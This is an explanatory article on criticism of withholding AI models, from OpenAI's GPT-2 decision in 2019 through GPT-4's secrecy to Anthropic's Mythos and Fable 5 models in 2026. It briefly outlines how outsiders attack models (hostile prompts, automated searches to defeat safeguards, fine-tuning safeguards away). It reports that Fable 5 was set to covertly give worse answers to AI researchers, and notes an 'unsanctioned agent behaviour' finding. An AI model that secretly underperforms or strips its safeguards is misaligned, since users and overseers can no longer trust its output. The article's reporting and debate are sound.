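# Criticism of withholding AI models: slower safety research and inflated public fear

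## What withholding a model means, and what OpenAI did with GPT-2

A developer withholds an AI model when it announces or uses the model but denies the public its weights, access to it, or both. Some developers do this to protect a product. The dispute here is about withholding a model for fear that somebody will misuse it. It began in February 2019, when OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, described a text-writing program called GPT-2 but broke with custom by declining to publish the full version. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane writes that researchers routinely put the model online with the paper, and are expected to, so that others can check the result and build on it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for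 safety reasons before.

### Weights and the ladder of access

A language model is a program that continues text. Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019) compared GPT-2 to a supercharged autocomplete, in which someone types the first line of a news story and the program supplies the rest. The program contains a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations. Each connection in the web has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one calculation affects the next. During training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of real text, and the network gives a probability for every word that might come next. An automatic procedure compares that prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been a little better. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. To write something new, the trained program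 uses the text so far to calculate probabilities for the next word, picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and starts again.

A model's weights contain what it has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and look inside it. Developers therefore have to decide how much to share. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a gradient of options from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale.

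On the lowest rung outsiders have nothing, and may not know that the model exists. Only the developer's own staff can study it.

At the next level of access, the developer publishes samples of the model's output, usually with a paper. Researchers can read about the method, criticise the tests and try to train something comparable, but they cannot query the model. The developer also chooses the samples, and Solaiman warns that a hand-picked selection gives little idea of what a system can generally do or how biased it is.

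A developer can also let people use a model without giving them a copy. The model stays on the developer's computers, and people reach it through a website, a chat application or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to it. Researchers call this black-box access because users see only the inputs and outputs, not what happens in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers can do with such access. They can run standard tests, write hostile prompts by hand, search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and try attacks that worked on another model. The paper compares this to evaluating software without being able to read or change its code. Some APIs reveal a little more, such as the probability of each word, which makes certain attacks easier to target. Some also let customers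 fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The developer can monitor what users do, limit how much they use the model, and cut off their access.

A developer that vets users must also decide how much access to give them. It might give an approved laboratory an ordinary chat window or the weights themselves. Third-party evaluators who test models before release have mostly had black-box access and little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that two outside evaluators had for less than a week. Still, approved testers can receive things that no paying customer gets, such as a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, so that they can measure its capabilities and not just which requests it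 will answer. Vetting also works much better while the model stays on the developer's machines. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, began by letting people use a hosted version, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked twelve days later.

The most open form of release is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. This gives researchers white-box access, meaning they can see the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and can compute gradients, which measure how the result would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Casper and colleagues argue that this access lets researchers find failures that black-box testing tends to miss, trace bad behaviour to the mechanisms that produce it, and fine-tune the model to learn whether it has a dormant harmful ability. They also describe a slightly more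 restricted arrangement, in which the researcher may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it.

Even publishing a model's weights does not give outsiders full access. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private, so outsiders cannot examine what the model learned from, and a very large model will not run on ordinary hardware. Greater access also brings greater risk. A malicious user can fine-tune the safeguards away on a private computer, unobserved, and Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. A company can still close an API that it opened too early, which is why most arguments about withholding are about whether to release the weights.

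### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI, then a non-profit, used two levels of release for GPT-2 at once. It announced this in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a blog post with a technical paper attached. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth learning from, the team collected links posted on the forum Reddit that had received at least three points of "karma", which users give to show approval.

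OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word. The model could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, though far less well than specialised systems. It did best at continuing text. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, it scored 63 per cent; the previous record was 59, and people score above 95. In one sample, it continued a human-written opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes by adding a discoverer, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and describing the valley. OpenAI was fairly frank about the model's failures. A good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

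The post listed four ways people might misuse such systems: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and the like). It also listed benign uses, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. OpenAI published the paper, the code for drawing samples from a model, and a much smaller version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth of the full size. It withheld the dataset, the training code, the weights of the full model, and two intermediate-sized models mentioned in the paper. The small model came under a standard open-source licence with an added line asking users to act responsibly and to label what they made with it. Shevlane doubts that the line was legally enforceable and knows of no attempt to enforce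 it.

Outside researchers could therefore inspect the small model, fine-tune it and attack it in any way that white-box access allows. For the large model, which had caused the worry, they had only a paper and some samples. Without OpenAI's help or the means to train a copy, they could not find out whether a weakness in the small model also existed in the large one, or whether a method for detecting the small model's text would also detect the large model's.

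OpenAI hedged the decision heavily. It called the release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security term for keeping a flaw private until someone can fix it, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish the work, and claimed only that its approach would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It never argued that it could prevent others from ever gaining the capability, and it conceded that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing the progress of AI as a whole. OpenAI promised to return to the subject publicly in six months. It did so sooner, and by November 2019 it had published the full model.

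### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people know the episode by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's post. The day after the announcement, the *Independent* ran a story by Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which attributed the judgement to OpenAI in both the headline and the opening sentence. Another headline, which The Verge quoted a week later, described the program as "kept locked up for the good of humanity".

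The phrase expresses a firm judgement about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had expressed a doubt, and much of its worry was about what would come after GPT-2. Jack Clark, then the lab's policy director, likewise looked ahead in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), where he estimated that the technology would need one or two years to mature before it could be used for disinformation or propaganda. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, complained to The Verge that people should "distinguish what we said from what others said", but granted that the lab should have more clearly separated GPT-2's abilities from the risks of the broader class it belonged to.

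That concession seems right. The second paragraph of the post says that OpenAI is not releasing the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications, and a reporter in a hurry could shorten that to "too dangerous" without much distortion. But the uncertainty was lost, and it was still missing in 2026, when Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* said that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to be released.

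OpenAI's decision to show the model to journalists first also caused resentment. The lab briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time, and let some of them try the program. Axios tested it, as did MIT Technology Review, which noted that the public would get only a simplified version. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduced a Twitter post by Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, who wrote that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had. Brundage told The Verge that the lab had consulted outside experts about the risks, but did not claim that they had tested the model. Brundage responded to the charge that the lab had fed the hype by saying that it had told journalists the model sometimes breaks, and had hoped that those who tried it would note where it did.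 Brundage said this had happened, though perhaps less than the lab had imagined.

### The decision inside OpenAI

Shevlane interviewed people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the field between 2019 and 2021, and their accounts show that GPT-2's dangers were only part of the motive. The idea of holding research back was older than the model. In early 2018 OpenAI staff and academics, many at Oxford and Cambridge, wrote a long report on the malicious use of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay or abstain from publishing. In a charter adopted soon afterwards, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. One of the report's authors told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to act on them.

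OpenAI developed GPT-2 during the same year, and staff often played with it. A senior member of the lab, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled asking colleagues whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern and finding that most of them, Cameron included, were confused. Some said not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Another interviewee mentioned the misinformation that had spread on Facebook around recent elections, and how readily GPT-2 wrote stories that were wholly untrue. The model kept improving with more training. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news in an airport about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The samples, which Cameron posted to colleagues with a note of how few attempts each had taken, alarmed people.

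OpenAI was worried about fake news, but it also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", a stance against publishing everything by default, and a second member of the policy team agreed that there was some symbolism in it. The reasoning was that AI was advancing fast, and that the field would not be ready in a few years, when its habits would matter, unless it started changing them while the change still looked like a joke.

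OpenAI timed its announcement partly in response to Google. On 29 January 2019, about two weeks earlier, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a design related to the one behind GPT-2, and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that Google would soon do the same work and withhold none of it. If another lab published first, withholding GPT-2 would achieve little, and OpenAI would lose its chance to shape how people talked about machines that write.

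These are recollections by people with a stake in the story, and Cameron gave them after the controversy. However, the remark about symbolism does not flatter the lab, and it fits OpenAI's earlier public statement that it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for later decisions. The remark matters for judging the episode because evidence that GPT-2 was harmless bears on the first motive but hardly on the second.

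Within days, critics complained that OpenAI had shut out the researchers who might have found the model's faults and built defences against it, and that it had frightened the public over a program that did not warrant fear. Both complaints returned in April 2026, when Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defensive security work with chosen partners. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traced that decision directly back to February 2019.

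## The view that withholding slows safety research

The complaint that OpenAI had shut out useful researchers depends on a view of how people find out what is dangerous about a model. No single critic of the GPT-2 decision set out the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

1. When a developer finishes a model, nobody yet knows all the harm it could do.
2. Many outside people, each trying different things, will find more of its risks than one laboratory can.
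3. They need the model itself to do this.
4. Determined attackers can build a comparable model of their own.
5. Withholding therefore costs defenders more than it costs attackers.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about attackers. Without that claim, it shows that withholding does some harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit.

### The critics of 2019

In *OpenAI's Recent Announcement* (2019), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have. EFF argued that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks without anything like a rigorous assessment, and that withholding the model blocked independent researchers from studying those risks and looking for ways to reduce them. It thought this especially bad because powerful actors could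 recreate all of the risks without OpenAI's help. It also doubted that any single organisation could assess the effects of its own work objectively.

EFF also worried about the longer-term effect on the field's habit of open publication, which puts social pressure on private laboratories to share data and code they have commercial reasons to keep to themselves. If a respected lab excused itself, others might follow. Shevlane found that some did, with Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withholding at least one model on grounds of risk within about a year. EFF would count that as damage, but some people at OpenAI had hoped to set a precedent, so for them it was closer to success.

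Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 counterproductive in a discussion with two of the lab's researchers, which VentureBeat reported in February 2019. Anandkumar argued that it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, and did little to stop malicious groups, who could work from OpenAI's own blog post and paper. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, also doubted that withholding the model would do much to stop attackers. In an essay that Zeus News reproduced, Lipton called GPT-2 the sort of ordinary step that any of tens of equally strong labs might take within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding it.

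The price of copying GPT-2 could explain how the model is easy for some to copy but hard for academics, as Anandkumar claims. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, based his estimate on the earlier GPT, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so it would need about eighty processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost around $50,000, and Howard doubled that to allow for trial and error. A government that wanted to disrupt an election would happily pay $100,000, but a student could not afford it.

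But the same sum also keeps out poor attackers. Two of the four misuses OpenAI listed were spam and phishing, and the mass production of abusive posts, and many people who do these things have no more money than a student. Anandkumar and Lipton answered the concern about foreign intelligence services but not the one about petty fraudsters. Howard did not claim to have settled the matter. Release would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding would leave fewer defences and less public understanding, and he wrote, "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me."

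Hugh Zhang, a researcher in language processing at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that public awareness could protect society from deceptive technologies. Zhang distinguished these technologies, such as faked video, which act on the mind, from destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, which act on the physical world. In Zhang's view, society has to restrict access to the worst destructive technologies, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang gave the example of doctored photographs. Stalin erased political enemies from pictures when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability, but Zhang thought society had come through thirty years of it more or less unharmed because everybody knows about Photoshop.

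People can know about a model without having a copy, though, and OpenAI's announcement had just publicized this one. Zhang answered that only specialists read a research blog, while things people build from open code reach everyone, as a website of computer-generated faces had recently done. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. That objection seems fair. Someone has to doctor each photograph, whereas a language model can produce articles unattended, and readers who know that forgeries exist still cannot tell which articles are forged.

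Zhang had a stronger case in asking for a way to check OpenAI's claims. People would trust OpenAI because of its reputation, Zhang argued, but it had earned that reputation with earlier open work, and other labs might lie. Zhang also complained that OpenAI had picked both the best stories and a flattering prompt, because nonsense is hard to notice in a story about unicorns that speak English. In the unicorn sample, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. The article at first linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the raw output was much closer to the selected stories. This mistake somewhat supports the case for access, since Zhang could have generated more samples with the model.

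### The analogy with responsible disclosure

OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a comparison EFF thought so broken as to be useless. In computer security, researchers keep a flaw secret for a reasonable time so that the company that makes the program can write a patch. EFF saw no such purpose or time limit in GPT-2's case. No company could patch people's willingness to believe what they read, and OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the model. EFF added that no finite period of silence would lessen the danger. It said powerful institutions would use the time to reproduce the work, while the people who needed to understand it would learn nothing.

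EFF was right that there was no vendor and, at the time, no release date, since OpenAI had promised only to discuss its decision again within six months. But the claim that no delay could help goes too far. Howard also drew the comparison with security, but more loosely. Security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help the community prepare before they publish the details, and an attack that arrives before anyone has prepared is called a zero-day. Howard expected a copy of GPT-2 to take at least a couple of months to appear, welcomed that time to prepare, and hesitated to encourage the AI field to accept zero-day threats. On this reading, social networks and newspapers can use a delay to get ready even though they have nothing to patch. Zhang, who wanted the model released, also allowed for a small delay and asked OpenAI to commit to a specific date.

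The comparison fits Claude Mythos much better. Anthropic judged Mythos dangerous because it finds software flaws, and vendors can patch those. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), contrasted the vague worry about GPT-2 with Anthropic's plan to give the model to security firms so they could repair the world's most important programs first. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026), Anthropic said that most of the flaws were still unpatched or within the repair period that disclosure rules allow. EFF's question about the date is still hard to answer, because the model can find new flaws after the known ones are patched, so a developer can't tell from a list of completed repairs when the model itself is safe to release.

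### Safety as a question for the field

Some of the anger in 2019 was about who had the authority to judge GPT-2's safety. Shevlane concluded from the interviews that many AI researchers saw this as a research question for their field, not one company, to answer. They had a practical reason, which was that models had become too complicated for the papers introducing them to describe fully, and the field learned what a new model could do by sharing it. A postdoctoral researcher whom Shevlane calls Bellamy said people would be less clear about a model's good and bad uses if they could not all try different things with it. Alexis, a doctoral student, was sceptical of any advance until people could probe it, test it and build on it.

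Researchers normally share their work with one another, and the public gets it as a side effect because anybody can download it. OpenAI instead planned to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2 from the field until it thought they were safe to release to everyone. Specialists in language models had to wait as long as the general public, while journalists got access earlier. Shevlane found that many of these specialists took offence.

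OpenAI did make exceptions for some outside researchers. It announced partnerships with them in May 2019, and its follow-up in August mentioned four groups. These groups studied how easily disinformation fools people, how terrorists and extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and how to detect its text. OpenAI had to approve the research, and a licence barred the partners from using the model for anything else or passing it on.

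A group at the University of Washington applied but found it could not do its research on the terms offered. Rowan, a member of the group, told Shevlane that OpenAI would provide a demonstration page running the second or third largest model, without the weights, and would not let the group change how the program chose its words. OpenAI's program picked each word from a fixed number of the most likely ones, perhaps a hundred, so its text never contained a really surprising word and was easy to detect. The group studied machine-written disinformation and wanted to test detectors against text that a cleverer opponent would produce, which required control over the word choice. It gave up on OpenAI and trained its own model, Grover.

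### The objections to GPT-4's secrecy

The argument took a different form in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers but would not say how it had built the model. The 98-page technical report gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size and design, the computing power behind it, the training method and the data. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, made this passage famous by posting it on Twitter. Researchers had known GPT-2's design while lacking the model itself, but with GPT-4 they could study only the model's answers.

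Most of the objections concerned the training data. Ben Schmidt, then at Nomic AI, which maps large datasets, argued that a model takes on the biases of its data, so people need to know what is in the data before they can decide where not to use the model. OpenAI's record did not reassure him, because OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages by Reddit votes, and when Nomic mapped a public reconstruction of that collection, awful material was easy to find. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued that researchers who can see a dataset can also point out what is missing from it.

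Other critics said that GPT-4 was too secret to count as science. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported frustration among researchers, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the journal that closed models were "essentially dead-ends in science". William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, complained to VentureBeat that earlier OpenAI papers had given skilled readers enough detail to build something similar, but that the GPT-4 paper did not. In an essay quoted in Willison's *3rd April 2023* (2023), Anna Rogers argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and proposed that reviewers stop requiring authors to compare their own systems with them.

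Rogers' phrase is too strong if it refers to safety, because people who can only send prompts to a model still find failures in it. Rogers had scientific publication in mind, where the problem is that nobody can repeat a comparison with a system whose workings are unknown. Schmidt and Raicu have the better safety argument, because prompting a model cannot produce a list of what its training data left out.

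It is also unclear how far GPT-4 is a case of withholding for fear of misuse. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for the secrecy was competition. Schmidt suspected that OpenAI hid its data to make it harder for authors and artists to sue. Sutskever also gave a safety argument. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, he said of OpenAI's early openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," because it makes no sense to give away the code of something that will one day be extremely powerful. This reversed the founders' position in 2015, when Elon Musk, one of them, argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible. OpenAI's critics were now making a similar argument.

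### The complaint in 2026

Researchers who were refused a model by a lab in 2019 could sometimes train their own, but by 2026 they could not afford to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The report also says that the leading companies have more capable models for internal use than any they offer to the public.

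In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with the same hacking ability as Mythos but with strict safeguards. On page 13 of the system card, which describes the model's tests and limits, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give worse answers to people who seemed to be working on advanced language models, without their being able to tell. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that critics feared this would stop academics from measuring the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A researcher who got a poor result could not have known whether it reflected the model's actual ability or the restriction. Anthropic backed down the next day and said it would openly pass such requests to a weaker model.

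An old dispute over who should have authority over AI research also resurfaced. Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, said that Anthropic had seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* (2026) reports the remark and an apology from Anthropic, which said it had "made the wrong trade-off".

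Days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more powerful version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic suspended both models for all customers. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter of protest, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own programs, not to study the model itself. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026), the letter argued that defenders needed such tools to repair code faster than adversaries could attack it, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. It also called Mythos-class models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", since several other models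 could do it. That helps to show that attackers lost little from the ban, but it equally suggests that defenders lost little, because they could use the other models too.

Third-party evaluators have the plainest grievance, and those outside the United States had trouble getting access from the start. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* (2026) reported in April that Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic about Mythos but had not been able to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models, had tested Mythos, but in September Anthropic excluded the institute for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic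 could withhold new AI models* (2026). American bodies did test it, so it still received some outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave no public reason for the exclusion, and British officials suspected protectionism.

### Which premises survive

OpenAI's staff supplied good evidence that a developer does not know a new model's risks and cannot discover them alone. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who debated Anandkumar, said the lab had been cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use GPT-2 more for good than for harm. Two months after the announcement, a colleague of Cameron, the senior staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, said they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. Outsiders have continued to find problems in newer models. The British institute reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5 shortly before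 Anthropic reportedly denied it access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

AI researchers are not always the right outsiders to consult. Robin, another of Shevlane's interviewees, said they could help a lot with the technical problem of detecting machine-written text. But Robin said no one in the AI community had a clue how to think about the way somebody might use such text to topple a government in East Africa, whereas experts on disinformation did. The answer depends on who wants to deceive whom and on which newspapers and social networks people trust, which researchers can't learn from a model's weights. Shevlane adds that researchers have an interest in treating a social problem as a technical one, because they can then write papers about it. This narrows the jurisdiction claim, but the case for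 outside help remains, since OpenAI could work with only a handful of the world's social scientists.

How much access to a model researchers need depends on what they are studying. The Washington group had to control how the model selected words. Researchers testing whether readers believe machine-written news need only enough samples of it, which a lab can provide without releasing anything else.

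The claim that attackers can build their own models is weaker now that few groups can afford to build a leading one, but an attacker may only have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. In July 2026 the British institute measured how far open-weight models lagged behind leading ones in hacking ability, and warned that defenders had "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Withholding therefore does deprive attackers of time, and the conclusion that it hurts defenders more depends on what each side could have done with that time.

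The conclusion also depends on an assumption that critics seldom state, that studying a dangerous thing shows people how to defend against it. Shevlane asked Rowan why giving the public a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous, if releasing a text generator together with a detector makes it safer. Rowan agreed that nobody should hand out machine guns, but said that researchers at least should have them, since a world full of guns would need fundamental research into better protection. Shevlane replies in the thesis that Rowan is assuming that studying the gun will reveal a defence, and sometimes it won't. Another researcher, Samwell, made the same point about nuclear weapons, saying that wide access to the early technology would not have produced great defences, and called the opposite view motivated reasoning. Even a good detector of machine-written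 text is little use unless websites will pay to run it and readers care about the result.

Rowan's answer also changed the proposal, from giving the model to everyone to giving it to researchers. This matters because Alexis, the sceptical doctoral student, noticed a problem while defending openness. Sharing a model lets the field work out whether it can be misused, "and at that point, it's too late, if you've clarified that it can be". This is a real problem if the lab shares the weights, because nobody can recall them, whereas a lab that has held a model back too long can still publish it. The critics' premises therefore support letting researchers in early much more strongly than publishing the weights at once, and some of the critics had asked for little more than that. EFF's minimum demand was full access for academics, and Zhang would have accepted a release date.

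## The view that withholding inflates public fear

Many of the people who wanted GPT-2 released also accused OpenAI of hype, by which they meant at least three things. Some thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Others thought its announcement was bound to cause alarm, however dangerous the model was. And some thought OpenAI had gained attention, money or influence from the alarm, perhaps on purpose.

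These claims need different evidence. A critic who says a developer overstated a danger has to compare the developer's statements with what the model can do. A critic who blames the announcement needs to know what journalists received and how they interpreted it, and ideally how they covered a similar model that a lab announced more quietly. A critic who says the developer gained has to identify the money or influence and trace it to the alarm. The charge that the developer planned all this also needs evidence of intent, such as internal messages. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a developer could warn honestly of a real danger but handle the press badly and profit from the alarm.

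### Whether OpenAI overstated the danger

Delip Rao, a specialist in computer-written text who had worked on detecting fake news, gave the most detailed argument that withholding had inflated public fear. Rao told The Verge that poor writing rarely holds back people who spread fake news, because they make much of it by copying and pasting bits of other stories. A better writing program wouldn't help spammers much either, because spam filters also check signals such as the sender's recent activity and IP address.

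The point about spam is hard to answer, but the point about fake news is weaker because OpenAI had written about cost as well as quality. It had warned that such technologies were making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, explained why cost might matter in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, an essay republished by the website KDnuggets. Lowe noted that governments already recruit thousands of people to write slanted comments. A program that did the same work would let groups that can't afford to do this run large campaigns, and would let governments run even larger ones. Lowe expected this to work because people are heavily influenced by how many others seem to share a view. Copying and pasting can't easily imitate a thousand people who each put the same opinion in their own words.

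However, Lowe was describing an imaginary program that wrote as well as a person, and thought it hard to say whether GPT-2 itself warranted the caution.

Rao also complained that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that GPT-2 was dangerous, and that the words "too dangerous" had been "casually thrown out". The complaint about proof is fair, since OpenAI listed four misuses and published no test of any of them. But "too dangerous" was the newspapers' phrase, and OpenAI's own text was heavily hedged. It was therefore much easier for critics to show that the headlines exaggerated the model's danger than to show that OpenAI did.

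Miles Brundage's reply to The Verge relied on this difference and on the distinction between GPT-2 and the broader class of systems it belonged to, which he admitted OpenAI had blurred. His reply answers the charge that OpenAI called GPT-2 a menace. But it makes the warning harder to check, because nobody in 2019 could test a model that did not exist yet, and it doesn't explain why a worry about future models was a reason to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI staff later told Shevlane that they wanted to set a precedent, which explains the decision better than anything Brundage said at the time.

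In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, an essay reproduced by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton objected that OpenAI treated an ordinary step as something special. In a Twitter post quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*, Lipton wrote that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was "how *unremarkable* the technology is". Lipton did think the risk was real, and had considered such forgery a danger since training a network in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

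One of the essay's readers, who ran a centre for health communication at Northwestern University, disagreed. The reader had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s but had not known that programs could now write long, coherent passages, and suggested that specialists no longer saw how remarkable this was. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, but not through a splashy press release. At least one specialist, Lowe, was shocked by GPT-2's story about unicorns. Lowe remembered searching an earlier system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context.

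Lipton also confuses how new a model is with how dangerous it is. Even if a field improves in small, predictable steps, one of them will make the text good enough to fool people, and it is difficult to say in advance which one. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who compared forecasting AI to trading shares. Clark wrote that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

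### How OpenAI gave out the news

Some critics objected only to how OpenAI announced its decision. Shevlane quotes an AI researcher who thought OpenAI was right to withhold the larger model but had explained its decision in the wrong way and to the wrong audience, the media. Another complained that OpenAI had "spoon fed" reporters the idea that AI is scary, a story they could not resist, before discussing the matter with academics.

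Rao thought that OpenAI had primed the press with its own narrative and that the embargo had made the distortion worse. An embargo could do this because reporters who all publish at once can't first read one another's stories or see how experts react to them. OpenAI's material was also confusing. According to The Next Web, about half of the email it sent to journalists was about GPT-2 and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. A reporter who combined the two would conclude that GPT-2 was the model people needed protection from. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not", but it also blamed journalists, saying that much of their reporting was thorough but their headlines were not. The Guardian told readers in its headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web suggested that an accurate headline would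 have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator".

Lipton put more of the blame on the news business. Some people will read about AI even in weeks when little happens, and editors want to keep those readers. Reporters have little time, and a famous lab's blog is just reliable enough to use as a source. On this account, any well-known lab can turn a modest result into a worldwide story, even if it withholds nothing.

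The evidence shows that OpenAI's method produced a burst of similar stories on one day, but not that a different method would have produced calm ones. The Next Web called the embargo "par for the course", so it alone can't explain why this story was more alarming than others. The decision to withhold was unusual enough to be news, and reporters would probably have led with it however they learned of it. OpenAI could more easily have changed whom reporters talked to. EFF suggested that OpenAI might at least have hosted a discussion between journalists and experts from inside and outside the field, where reporters could have heard how ordinary the technique was before they wrote their headlines.

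### What OpenAI gained

Lowe's essay contains the clearest account of the supposed publicity motive, although Lowe did not endorse it. The theory is that OpenAI withheld the model to prompt sensational stories, knowing that news outlets would give its research more coverage if they could present AI as dangerous. The stories would make the lab better known and its work on AI safety seem more valuable. Lowe thought some of the facts fitted this theory. OpenAI clearly cared about its reputation, and it had invited journalists to write about the model. Publicity would probably also bring in donations, since OpenAI was a non-profit. Its blog post ended by telling readers who were excited about such models that it was hiring.

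Lipton saw a pattern in OpenAI's history. The *New York Times* had earlier covered the lab's demonstration that a program rewarded for the wrong thing learns to do the wrong thing, which Lipton considered unsurprising. But Lipton found it plausible that the fake articles GPT-2 wrote had genuinely worried the staff.

In August 2019 MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye" with GPT-2. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of a 2020 investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, says that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in early 2019 and soon afterwards accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Shevlane found that onlookers connected these events and assumed that OpenAI had raised the alarm to attract investors.

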